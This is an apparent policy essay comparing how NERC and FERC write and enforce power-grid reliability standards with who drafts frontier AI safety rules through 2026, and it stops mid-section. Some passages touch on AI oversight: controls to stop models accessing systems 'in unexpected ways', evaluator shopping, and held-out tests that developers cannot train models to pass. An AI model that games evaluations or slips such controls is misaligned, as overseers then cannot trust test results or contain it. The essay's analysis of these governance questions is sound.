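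Six days after the order, 3.8 gigawatts of load went offline in Northern Virginia, the largest event of its kind PJM had seen (Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*). Yet NERC (2026) narrowed its registration proposal on August 19 in response to comments. It raised both thresholds, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026). Walton reported that the thresholds were 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts by the final ballot on the standards in October.

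A 30-megawatt data center that would have had to register under the April draft could therefore stay outside the rules. NERC's working group on large loads thought that several 100-megawatt sites might pose less risk than a single 500-megawatt site, which is some reason to concentrate on the largest sites. But small data centers in the same area can all disconnect during the same fault. NERC had made a similar point about cyberattacks on many small facilities when it proposed CIP-003-11.

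The drafts that NERC (2026) posted in August cover how data centers connect to the grid, what data they must share, how they communicate with grid operators, and how their protective equipment works with the grid's. The working group had suggested a ride-through requirement, but none of the titles mentions ride-through. NERC may add such a requirement in the second phase of its project, and PJM was considering ride-through standards of its own.

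According to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026), NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November. NERC's Standards Committee had authorized the project only eight months earlier, and no board override was needed. NERC moved much faster than it had on cold weather, and it started the work before FERC ordered it to. The companies it plans to regulate also have a say in the process. For example, a Google employee holds one of the two seats for large electricity customers on the technical committee that oversees the working group.

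### Two assessments of NERC

Law professors Macey, Welton and Wiseman argue in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* that the conditions that once justified self-regulation no longer hold. Competition has weakened the interests that the old monopolies shared, and the grid has to absorb much more solar and wind power while coping with more extreme weather. A body that depends on agreement among established companies may be slow to adopt the new approaches these changes require. They therefore want more public control over reliability.

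First and Faugust are more positive. They think the system has adapted well under FERC's oversight, moving from rigid rules toward more flexible, risk-based ones. In their view, FERC has used directives when NERC was too slow, and NERC has sped up its own procedures. They would still prefer FERC, NERC and the industry to agree on a problem before drafting begins, so that FERC has to step in less often. They concede that it "remains to be seen" whether NERC's changes are enough. Although they wrote in a personal capacity, they were partly assessing their own agency's work.

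The record on cold weather standards supports the critics' argument about delay. A NERC committee dismissed the risk in 2013, and plant owners later voted on rules that would cost them money to follow. But more public control might not have solved the problem, because FERC already had the power to order a standard and did not use it for a decade.

The record since 2021 is better, and First and Faugust are right that the system can now produce a standard in about two years. But most of the improvement came after FERC set deadlines or a disaster made the danger obvious, so it is stronger evidence for federal oversight than for letting the industry write the rules. The main exception is the work on data centers, which NERC began on its own, but that proposal became narrower before it reached FERC.

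## What penalty settlements did and did not change, 2007 to 2026

Penalties only enforce a standard's existing text, while directives and remands change it. Until NERC had a cold-weather standard, it could not fine a plant owner for doing nothing to prepare for extreme cold. Similarly, an AI developer that ran every test in a weak set of evaluation requirements could not be fined for failing to do more.

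In settlements, FERC and NERC have often persuaded companies to do more than the standards require. Fear of fines may also affect how companies vote on later drafts of standards.

### How a violation becomes a penalty

Regional bodies such as Texas RE do most of the enforcement on NERC's behalf. They learn about violations from scheduled audits, spot checks and companies' own reports, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2019). A company may report itself because an audit is coming. NERC's *Notice of Penalty* (2019) describes ten violations that one company found while preparing for a cybersecurity audit.

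The regional body and the company then usually negotiate a settlement. First and Faugust report that NERC published 1,025 violations in a short spreadsheet format from 2011 to 2020, and all but 44 had a settlement. A committee of NERC's board approves the terms before NERC sends FERC a notice of penalty, which starts a 30-day review period.

In 2008, FERC decided to review settlements as closely as contested penalties. Its staff look over each batch of notices, but as of 2025 FERC had reexamined all the evidence in only one case, in which it upheld a $52,000 fine. So in practice, the regional body and the company usually decide the penalty amount.

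FERC has used its own power to investigate after major blackouts, usually with NERC. Its enforcement staff negotiate a settlement and the commissioners vote on it. FERC lists 14 such reliability settlements between October 2009 and May 2015 and none since, though the list may be out of date.

The maximum penalty is $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* (current to August 13, 2026). The limit was $1 million when the program began, and FERC last raised it in January 2025. A single violation that lasted a year could in theory cost a company about $578 million, but actual penalties have been far smaller.

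### The 2008 Florida blackout

On February 26, 2008, an engineer from Florida Power & Light (FPL) went to a substation in Miami to test a faulty switch. He turned off the main protection and its backup, and both were off for about 37 minutes. He told the control room only about the main protection, and the dispatcher didn't understand that it was off. When the dispatcher opened the switch at the engineer's request, it failed and caused a short circuit. Equipment farther away took about 1.7 seconds to isolate the fault, long enough to disrupt the grid across much of Florida. About 950,000 customer accounts lost power, most of them for less than two hours.

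FPL agreed to a $25 million penalty without admitting any violation. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2009), the company paid $10 million to the US Treasury and $10 million to NERC. It could spend the other $5 million on improvements that went beyond the standards, but had to pay in cash whatever it had not committed within three years. It agreed not to recover the money through its rates.

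FPL had about 4.5 million customer accounts, so the penalty came to about $5.56 per account. Even if the average account brought in only $1,000 a year, the penalty would have been just over half a percent of annual revenue. A company would notice a fine of that size, but could reasonably decide to risk it if complying would cost much more.

FPL's other promises may have mattered more than the money. It agreed to hire two more engineers to study its grid, retrain its control room staff and make reliability a factor in pay. It also had to send FERC and NERC quarterly progress reports, and an independent auditor would check its compliance after a year.

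The most expensive improvement may have been backup protection for transformers at the Miami substation and eight others with a similar layout. FPL had studied a fault at the Miami substation in 2001 and decided that it did not need this backup there. The agreement lists the work among improvements FPL was already making, not among its obligations, so FERC could not have enforced it in the same way as the obligations. The blackout was probably a stronger reason for the work than the settlement.

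Other utilities could learn little from the case about what the standards required. FERC named seven groups of standards that FPL had allegedly violated, but did not identify the specific requirements or explain how the facts amounted to violations. Commissioner Marc Spitzer supported the settlement but objected that this gave the industry "no meaningful information" about what FPL had done wrong.

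The Florida Reliability Coordinating Council, which enforced the standards in the region, was involved in the blackout too. It was also responsible for overseeing the region's grid in real time, but had hired FPL to do this from FPL's own control room. The council agreed to pay a $350,000 penalty, and FERC (2010) approved the settlement that March.

### The 2011 Southwest blackout

On the hot afternoon of September 8, 2011, a major transmission line in Arizona failed. The grid should have been able to keep running after the loss of any one line, but power shifted to smaller lines nearby and overloaded them. Within 11 minutes, the failures had spread to San Diego and Mexico. About 2.7 million customers lost power, some for up to 12 hours.

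FERC and NERC investigated six organizations and found mistakes in both planning and operations:

- Arizona Public Service owned the line that failed. It had relied on a general manual instead of studying the conditions expected that day, and broke four requirements, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2014).
- The Imperial Irrigation District, a public utility in southern California, broke ten requirements. In FERC's order on Imperial (2014), investigators found that its software had warned of a possible transformer overload 44 minutes before the line failed. The operator was not watching, and the system had no audible alarm.
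- The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of the state's grid. Its staff did not monitor how close the lines into San Diego were to an automatic shutoff, and FERC's order on CAISO (2014) lists three broken requirements.
- The Western Area Power Administration, part of the Department of Energy, broke four requirements. It had to fix the problems but paid no fine under FERC's order on the agency (2014).
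- The Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC) oversaw the whole western grid and also enforced the standards there. It broke nine requirements, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2015).
- Southern California Edison owned the automatic shutoff. It reached the smallest of the five financial settlements, which FERC's order on Edison (2014) approved.

| Organization | Total penalty | Cash | Improvements beyond the standards |
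|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona Public Service | $3.25 million | $2 million | $1.25 million |
| Imperial Irrigation District | $12 million | $3 million | $9 million |
| Southern California Edison | $650,000 | $250,000 | $400,000 |
| CAISO | $6 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| WECC | $16 million | $3 million | $13 million |
| Total | $37.9 million | $10.25 million | $27.65 million |

About 73 percent of the money went to improvements, compared with 20 percent in the FPL settlement. Imperial, for example, had to put its $9 million toward large batteries to support the grid, which were likely to cost much more. FERC (2015) reported that the other companies' improvements included better displays of grid conditions and equipment to keep voltage steady.

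Spending the money this way helps customers more than a payment to the Treasury would, but it probably also weakens the deterrent, because Imperial got batteries it could use and would have got nothing for a fine. Imperial is also publicly owned, so it has no shareholders to absorb a fine. WECC is a nonprofit funded by charges on utilities and others, so its penalty may have cost the utilities it oversaw more than the managers who made the mistakes.

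Earlier penalties had not prevented similar violations. Imperial had previously broken some of the same requirements. In July 2011, FERC approved a settlement with WECC that dealt partly with WECC's failure to keep track of automatic protection schemes on its grid. When the blackout happened two months later, WECC did not know how two such schemes would affect the grid. Two months is too short to judge the settlement's effect, but the violation it covered dated from 2008, so WECC had known about the problem for much longer.

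FERC still gave both organizations credit for having an "effective compliance program," which reduced their penalties. Imperial had failed to plan for the next day even though its program had its own staff, a hotline and yearly mock audits.

### The 2019 cybersecurity settlement

On January 25, 2019, NERC filed notice of a $10 million settlement with a utility it did not name, for 127 violations of the cybersecurity standards between 2015 and 2018. It was the largest cybersecurity penalty against a utility up to that time, according to Public Citizen's *FERC Should Require Naming the Utility Facing a Record Penalty*. SecurityWeek reported that E&E News and The Wall Street Journal had identified the company as Duke Energy.

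The violations included incomplete lists of the systems the company had to protect, missed training, and failures to follow its own procedures for changing equipment. NERC rated 13 of them as serious and most of the others as moderate. Reed Smith noted that NERC may treat a large number of violations as a serious risk even when most are less serious individually.

The $10 million penalty averaged about $79,000 per violation. The settlement also required the company to fix its continuing violations and take steps to comply in the future. By comparison, the Michigan utility DTE agreed in 2016 to pay $1.7 million for 36 cybersecurity violations, or about $47,000 each, according to the law firm Willkie (2019).

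Public Citizen and others asked FERC to make NERC name the company. In August 2019, FERC denied their requests to intervene. Commissioner Glick (2019) agreed but wrote that they had raised important concerns about secrecy. NERC has a good reason to hide details that would help an attacker. But when it also hides the name, customers and investors can't hold the company to account, so the company loses less from breaking the rules.

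### From every violation to the riskiest ones

At first, NERC and the regional bodies handled every violation with almost the same care. Even a minor one with no fine required a settlement agreement, evidence, a plan to fix the problem and proof that the company had fixed it. Companies reported more than 1,200 violations in 2008 alone, and a large backlog built up.

In October 2009, NERC sent FERC 564 older and fairly minor cases in a single filing. According to First and Faugust, 541 carried no fine, and the fines in the other 23 totaled $91,000. FERC accepted the filing and told NERC to match the paperwork to the seriousness of the violation.

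Two years later, NERC proposed a faster process called "Find, Fix, Track and Report." A company that had already fixed a low-risk problem would get a line in a spreadsheet instead of a formal penalty. NERC began with 117 possible violations. FERC approved the process in 2012 and later extended it to some moderate risks. But the process didn't clear cases much faster at first. The average age of a violation fell only from 11.9 months in 2012 to 11.2 months in 2013.

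In 2015, FERC approved a broader program that let the regional bodies focus their audits on the risks each company posed and resolve low-risk violations as "compliance exceptions" without a penalty. Some companies could also keep their own logs of minor problems after a review of their internal controls.

FERC set limits on this leniency. It made NERC publish the compliance exceptions, and in 2017 it refused to let NERC use them for moderate risks. In 2022 it rejected plans to end regular reporting of companies' self-logged problems and to drop the minimum frequency of audits for important grid operators. FERC said the changes would "remove from [its] review much of" NERC's enforcement.

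This system clearly uses staff time better, but it is uncertain whether it has made the grid more reliable. FERC wrote in 2014 that the direct benefit of the faster process was "difficult to gauge," and in 2024 it was still asking NERC for better measures of its enforcement. A fall in the number of formal penalties doesn't show whether reliability has improved, because NERC may just be recording the same violations differently.

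### Can a settlement make up for a weak standard?

A settlement can set stricter and clearer rules for one company. After the blackout, Imperial agreed to run a new study of its grid whenever conditions had changed materially. Under the agreement, material changes included the loss of 100 megawatts of local generation or of any internal transmission equipment at 92 kilovolts or above. By contrast, investigators had faulted Arizona Public Service for neither doing a new study nor properly assessing whether it needed one. Imperial's auditor could now check whether a loss met the agreed thresholds instead of debating whether a decision had been reasonable.

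The thresholds bound only Imperial, and even Imperial could later replace its procedures with improved ones. Other utilities, including its neighbors, could still use their own judgment about when conditions had changed enough. To apply the same thresholds to every utility, NERC would have needed to change the standard, which normally requires winning a ballot.

Similarly, before the blackout, WECC had not classified some of the Imperial transformers that overloaded as part of the "bulk electric system," the equipment the standards mainly cover. Imperial agreed to consider equipment below 100 kilovolts when it set its operating limits, but a penalty against Imperial could not change the definition for everyone else. FERC addressed that separately. In 2010 it ordered NERC to revise the definition, partly because the old one gave regional bodies broad discretion over what to include, as Moot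 describes.

FERC also has little leverage to negotiate a settlement without a violation. FPL and the Southwest organizations accepted extra duties to settle allegations that could have led to larger penalties. A company that has followed a weak standard has no such reason to agree, so settlements are least useful where the standards are weakest, such as on cold weather before 2021.

Enforcement can still help when a standard is vague rather than weak. If FERC explains why a company's conduct broke a general requirement, other companies can learn what FERC expects of them. The Southwest orders explained this much better than the Florida order because they matched specific conduct to specific requirements. But the companies neither admitted nor denied the violations, so no court tested FERC's reading of the standards.

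Drafters can also learn from violations where a standard needs work. In 2014, FERC encouraged NERC to build a "feedback loop" between enforcement and drafting. Ten years later, NERC was still proposing changes to improve it.

### Do fines make voters prefer vague standards?

Suppose NERC is considering two cold-weather rules for power plants. The first requires a plant to keep running at 10 degrees below zero. The second requires its owner to write a cold-weather plan and inspect the plant every year. An owner who takes every precaution may still break the first rule if a sensor freezes, but can prove compliance with the second by showing an auditor the plan and a dated checklist. Larger possible fines make the second rule more attractive, even to an owner who intends to protect the plant well.

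NERC has said that fear of fines affects drafting, and gave this as a reason for the grace period it proposed in 2024. It planned to decide which standards might qualify for it before anyone voted on them.

NERC added "identify, assess, and correct" language to the cybersecurity standards to keep small lapses from counting as violations, but FERC made NERC remove it. FERC later accepted much the same leniency in the 2015 enforcement program. Putting the leniency in enforcement was probably better, since the regional bodies could excuse a minor lapse without weakening the rule for serious ones.

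FERC's approach to fines may add to companies' fears. In 2010 it adopted penalty guidelines modeled on the federal sentencing guidelines for organizations. Moot argued that the penalty guidelines did too little to distinguish a reckless violation from an honest mistake, because the formula gave no specific credit for a lack of intent. If he was right, even a careful company has some reason to oppose a rule it might break by accident.

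But fear of fines can also make companies want clearer rules. Commissioner Philip Moeller, who shared Spitzer's objection to the Florida order, wrote that those who face penalties "need to know, in advance, what they must do" to avoid them. A company that knows exactly what an auditor will check has less to fear than one that must defend a judgment afterward. Liability may therefore lead voters to prefer rules that make compliance easy to document over vague ones.

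The evidence for any of this is thin. NERC's statement is general, was made in support of a change it wanted, and does not show that fear of fines weakened a particular standard. The cost of compliance is also hard to separate from the risk of penalties, since a rule that is easy to document is often cheaper to follow. An owner who votes against the 10-below rule may be worried about the fine, the price of insulation or both. Because so many minor violations bring no fine, the cost of compliance may well matter more than the risk of a penalty in most votes.

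## Who has drafted frontier AI safety rules, 2023 to December 2026

Frontier AI developers have written most of the safety rules that apply to them in the United States. They started with no regulator, and since 2023 the main question has been how much power to give one.

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House on a short, general list of voluntary commitments, such as testing models before release. Nobody could fine a company for ignoring them. The companies then wrote more detailed rules for themselves. Anthropic published a safety framework that September, OpenAI published one in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presents Google DeepMind's framework as an approach to future risks from advanced models.

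In a framework of this kind, a company usually lists dangerous abilities, explains how it will test for them (the evaluation requirements), and commits to certain safeguards if a model crosses a threshold (the mitigation requirements). But the company could also rewrite the framework, and it decided for itself whether it had complied.

### California's SB 53

California was the first state to give these frameworks legal force. SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

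California's legislature decided which subjects a framework must cover, but each developer decides what to promise on them. No state agency approves the framework. If a developer sets a very high threshold for calling a model dangerous, California has no equivalent of FERC's power to remand the framework or direct the developer to lower the threshold.

A developer may also change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains why. Suppose a company has promised to have outside experts test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. Skipping the test would break the law, but the company could probably skip it legally if it first removed the promise from its framework and published its reasons.

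The law may also discourage companies from making precise promises, much as fear of fines may lead utilities to prefer rules that are easy to document. A developer that promises to "assess biological risks appropriately" is harder to fine than one that promises to run a specific test with a set pass mark.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation counted three states with such laws by August (ARI, 2026).

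### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can comply. The European Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. Companies and hundreds of other participants could comment on the drafts, but companies did not vote on them. The Commission and the member states then reviewed and accepted the code.

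Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

The Act would also have let the Commission set common rules itself if the experts had missed their deadline or produced an inadequate code, so companies couldn't escape rules by blocking a strict draft.

The code still lets each signatory write its own framework and set the levels of risk it will accept, though the code specifies what the framework must address. The Commission can fine a developer that breaches the Act up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But under the Act, this power began only on August 2, 2026, a year after developers' duties took effect. That is too recent to show whether the Commission will challenge a framework that covers everything required but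 is lenient.

### Three proposals from the developers

In June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a plan for federal regulation. Under all three plans, developers would keep writing their own frameworks, at least at first. The plans differ on who should check those frameworks and whether anyone should be able to block a model.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) proposes a federal law based on the three state laws. It also proposes expanding the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but its job would not be "to approve or block deployments." If it missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model anyway.

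Under this plan, the government would largely control the evaluation requirement, while the developer would make the final decision about mitigation. The developer would have to publish the findings and how it responded, so ignoring a bad result would do some harm to its reputation.

OpenAI also wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, pointed out that OpenAI described this part in far more detail than the measurement methods and threshold definitions. Those methods and definitions would determine how strict the rules are. If Congress settled them last, it could replace working state laws with a federal law whose tests did not exist yet.

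Anthropic (2026) published its framework eight days later. The framework would require developers to "develop, publish, and follow" a safety framework and certify each year that they had complied. Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would also have to bring in at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models and publish a review.

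Anthropic also wants some way to block or deter dangerous releases, and lists several options without choosing one. A government agency might fine a developer, stop it from releasing more models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. The agency could act if, for example, an evaluator found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards.

One optional limit would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk. It could act only if the developer or the evaluator found a problem, or if the agency could show that the evaluation was missing or inadequate. The choice of evaluator would therefore be extremely important. Anthropic acknowledges that companies might engage in "evaluator shopping," seeking the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.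 Without a safeguard like this, an agency with a strong power to block models might rarely be able to use it.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 25, 2026) is the closest to the arrangement for the power grid. It proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization," or FARO, that the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. NERC is the first model it lists for FARO. The board would be made up of independent directors and industry representatives, and the organization could pay market salaries to attract experts.

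Google describes the government's role in such bodies as supervision and an "ultimate veto." FERC has relied much more on directives than on its veto, but Google's plan for frontier models does not mention letting the government order a standard, or write one if the industry's draft falls short.

Until FARO had its own standards, auditors would check once a year whether each company had followed its framework. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, called these audits "voluntary," although Google's paper would allow mandatory technical audits later. A company could respond to the findings before the auditor finished the report and sent it to FARO in confidence, but Anthropic's evaluators would publish their reviews. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and security details, but it also spares a company the embarrassment of a bad report. NERC spared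 the utility it fined in 2019 similar embarrassment by withholding its name.

### Blocking models without a written rule

The government's written policy was milder than any of these plans. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that encouraged developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

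In practice, the administration went much further that same month. After Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led the company to disable both that model and Mythos 5. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return, with no established procedure to follow. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. It released the model publicly in July after testing with the Commerce Department. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. Lawfare notes that informal negotiations ended both sets of restrictions.

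These were much harsher measures than a $1 million fine, and the industry had no vote on them. But there was no published standard that a company could have met in advance. ARI complained in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria." In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish the framework it used. Unless it is published, outsiders can't tell whether the government treats companies equally or is worried about the right risks.

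The episode also made the companies more interested in formal rules. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call." The companies wanted predictable rules, though not necessarily stricter ones.

### A supervised body that never arrived

On July 14, Hassabis proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would resemble FINRA, which polices US brokers under the SEC, and would get most of its money from the industry. It would write tests for AI models, decide which models were powerful enough to need them, and update the tests perhaps every quarter.

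At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would first develop its tests in consultation with the companies, then later build its own "held-out" tests, which developers couldn't see in advance and so couldn't train their models to pass.

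That change matters because a developer that helps write a test also learns how to pass it. Hassabis told Axios he wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board, which would also have seats for industry, government and open-source representatives. The people drafting the standards would then have less of a stake in them than the industry members who vote on NERC's. But the body would still depend on the companies for most of its money and, at the start, for much of its knowledge.

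The Treasury was already working on a similar plan. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Both Wall Street and the AI companies would have had a larger part in setting safety standards. Banks are potential victims of AI-assisted hacking and don't usually train frontier models, so they might have pushed for stricter tests. In the cold weather dispute, grid operators wanted a stricter rule than plant owners did for much the same reason.

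The chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised Hassabis' proposal. But David Sacks, who still advises Trump on technology, worried about competition from China and argued that America was "tying itself in knots," partly through calls for government approval of models.

The administration circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organization, but in late August The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the order had stalled. The order lacked enough support within the administration, according to Stan.

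### SAFA

The companies went ahead without the government. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three were already in talks before September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. By late September they had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and were considering candidates to run it.

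SAFA would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its founders have not said what it could do to a member that broke those standards. As The Information describes the plan, no government agency would oversee SAFA, so nobody outside it could reject a weak standard or order it to write a missing one.

This differs considerably from what the companies proposed. In June, OpenAI wrote that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone," must ultimately determine the rules. The companies can reasonably answer that they wanted a supervised body and the administration failed to create one. A private body could also develop tests that a regulator later adopts, much as NERC's voluntary standards became the basis for binding ones, though that took almost four decades and a major blackout.

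### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump signed an accord on frontier AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

The accord is voluntary. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president used the unveiling to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Some coverage, such as Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, called the accord "morally binding," which means a company would face criticism but no penalty for breaking its word. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"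 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

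- by December 31, 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls
- by January 31, 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls
- by the same date, aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance

These minimum standards are internal, so six companies may adopt six different minimums. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as wanting controls that stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways." One company might meet the January 31 deadline with a standard that requires a person to approve every new connection an AI agent makes, while another might meet it with a standard that only requires keeping a log and reviewing it once a month.

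The auditors have a similar problem. If a company's standard only requires it to keep a log, an honest auditor can confirm that the log exists and report full compliance. The companies also have no deadline for the auditors to finish. Still, deadlines make it easier to see who has done nothing, even though these companies, unlike NERC, have no legal duty to meet them.

| Step | Who writes the rules | Who outside the industry can reject them | Penalty for a breach |
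|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | The companies and the White House | The White House, before signing | None |
| SB 53 | The legislature sets the topics; each developer writes its framework | Nobody | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts; each signatory then writes its framework | The Commission and member states | Fines under the AI Act since August 2026 |
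| SAFA (planned) | A body founded by three developers | Nobody | Not announced |
| White House accord, 2026 | The White House and six companies; each then writes its internal standards | Nobody, for the internal standards | None |

### Are the leading developers forming a cartel?

Some smaller developers worry more about rules designed by their biggest competitors than about weak rules. On September 13, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but said the dispute is about who writes them and "whose interests the rules are protecting," as quoted by The Straits Times.

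The leading labs argue that they need common standards because they are racing one another. Hassabis wrote that competition drives rapid progress, but that frontier progress is outpacing people's understanding of the technology. A company that spends an extra month on testing may lose customers to its rivals unless they have to do the same. Google adds that a shared body could help with "coordination problems and information asymmetries," since each company knows things about its own models that the others don't.

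Their proposals would also exempt most small companies. Hassabis's would exclude any model below the frontier, including those from startups and universities. Anthropic's would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. So the rules would not stop a small company from starting out, but they would apply once it became big enough to compete with the companies that wrote them, when a cartel would most want to hold it back.

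The charge is harder to dismiss when it is about slowing down. Hassabis wants the standards body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the danger requires it. That could be very valuable for safety, but companies that are ahead might also like a slowdown for commercial reasons, especially if it applied to everyone behind them. OpenAI has asked for "legal certainty" so that developers can collaborate on safety.

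Hassabis' majority-independent board and federal oversight would both help address Cohere's concern about a conflict of interest, because someone without a stake in the market could reject a rule that mainly hurt competitors. SAFA as planned would not have the federal oversight. Cohere has its own interest in avoiding rules written by larger rivals, but that doesn't make its concern wrong.

### Are the rules drifting toward a floor?

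The state laws are some of the best evidence that AI rules tend to end up close to existing industry practice. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law." In California, for example, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required yearly outside audits. SB 53, which California later enacted, includes neither provision.

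A law based on industry practice can still raise the minimum standard. SB 53 required every large developer to publish a safety framework, as the more careful companies already did. This raised the minimum for the least careful companies, even if it changed little for the others. Whether the result is adequate depends on what the frameworks contain, which California left to the developers.

Some frameworks also tie a company's safeguards to what its rivals do. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and make sure the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause resembles the exemption in NERC's 2024 cold-weather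 standard, which let a plant owner skip a measure that similar plants had not broadly adopted. In both cases, the least careful companies can lower the requirements for the rest. The clause would be stronger evidence that safety requirements are loosening if OpenAI had used it.

Anthropic's original policy was to pause the development of more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to do this on its own, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

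Anthropic's argument may well be right about a single company, but every other developer can make it too. If each one waits for the others to commit, none of them pauses, even if all of them would prefer that everyone did. This problem is also the best argument for a common rule, since a company that knows its rivals must stop has much less reason to keep going. SB 53, which had been in force for less than two months, did not prevent Anthropic from replacing its framework, because the law requires developers to follow their current framework rather than to keep the old one.

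Some requirements have also become stricter. In May 2025, Anthropic applied tougher security and misuse safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the danger threshold in its framework. So a company will sometimes follow its own rules even when they are burdensome. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, whereas California allows 15 days. If the accord's signatories keep their word, they will also have outside auditors, which SB 53 does not require.

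The clearest decline has been in oversight of the rules. In July, Hassabis and the Treasury both wanted a federal agency above the standards body. By the end of September, the companies were planning a standards body with no agency above it, and the White House had signed an accord with no penalties. The change took about eleven weeks and had more to do with disagreement inside the administration than with any vote by the companies.

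A federal law could also weaken some of the stricter state requirements. Anthropic would accept a federal override of state frontier safety laws only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its own framework, a more demanding condition than OpenAI's. But Anthropic's framework gives developers 15 days to report an incident, as California does, so a federal law could meet that condition and still replace New York's 72-hour deadline with a 15-day one.

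## Who should draft AI evaluation and mitigation requirements

The record of FERC and NERC is a guide for AI regulation only where the electricity and AI industries are alike, and they differ in several ways that affect who should draft the rules.

### What carries over from the grid

Frontier AI has far fewer firms than the electricity or securities industries. NERC's example ballot had 496 voters, in segments that can include customers and the grid operators who suffer when plant owners are careless. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd*, capture is a bigger worry for a frontier AI body because it might begin with a handful of firms, while FINRA oversees more than 3,200. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each had one vote and a draft needed two-thirds to pass, four would have to vote yes. The three companies planning SAFA could then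 block any draft by voting together. The people most likely to suffer from a lax rule would have no vote unless the law gave them one.

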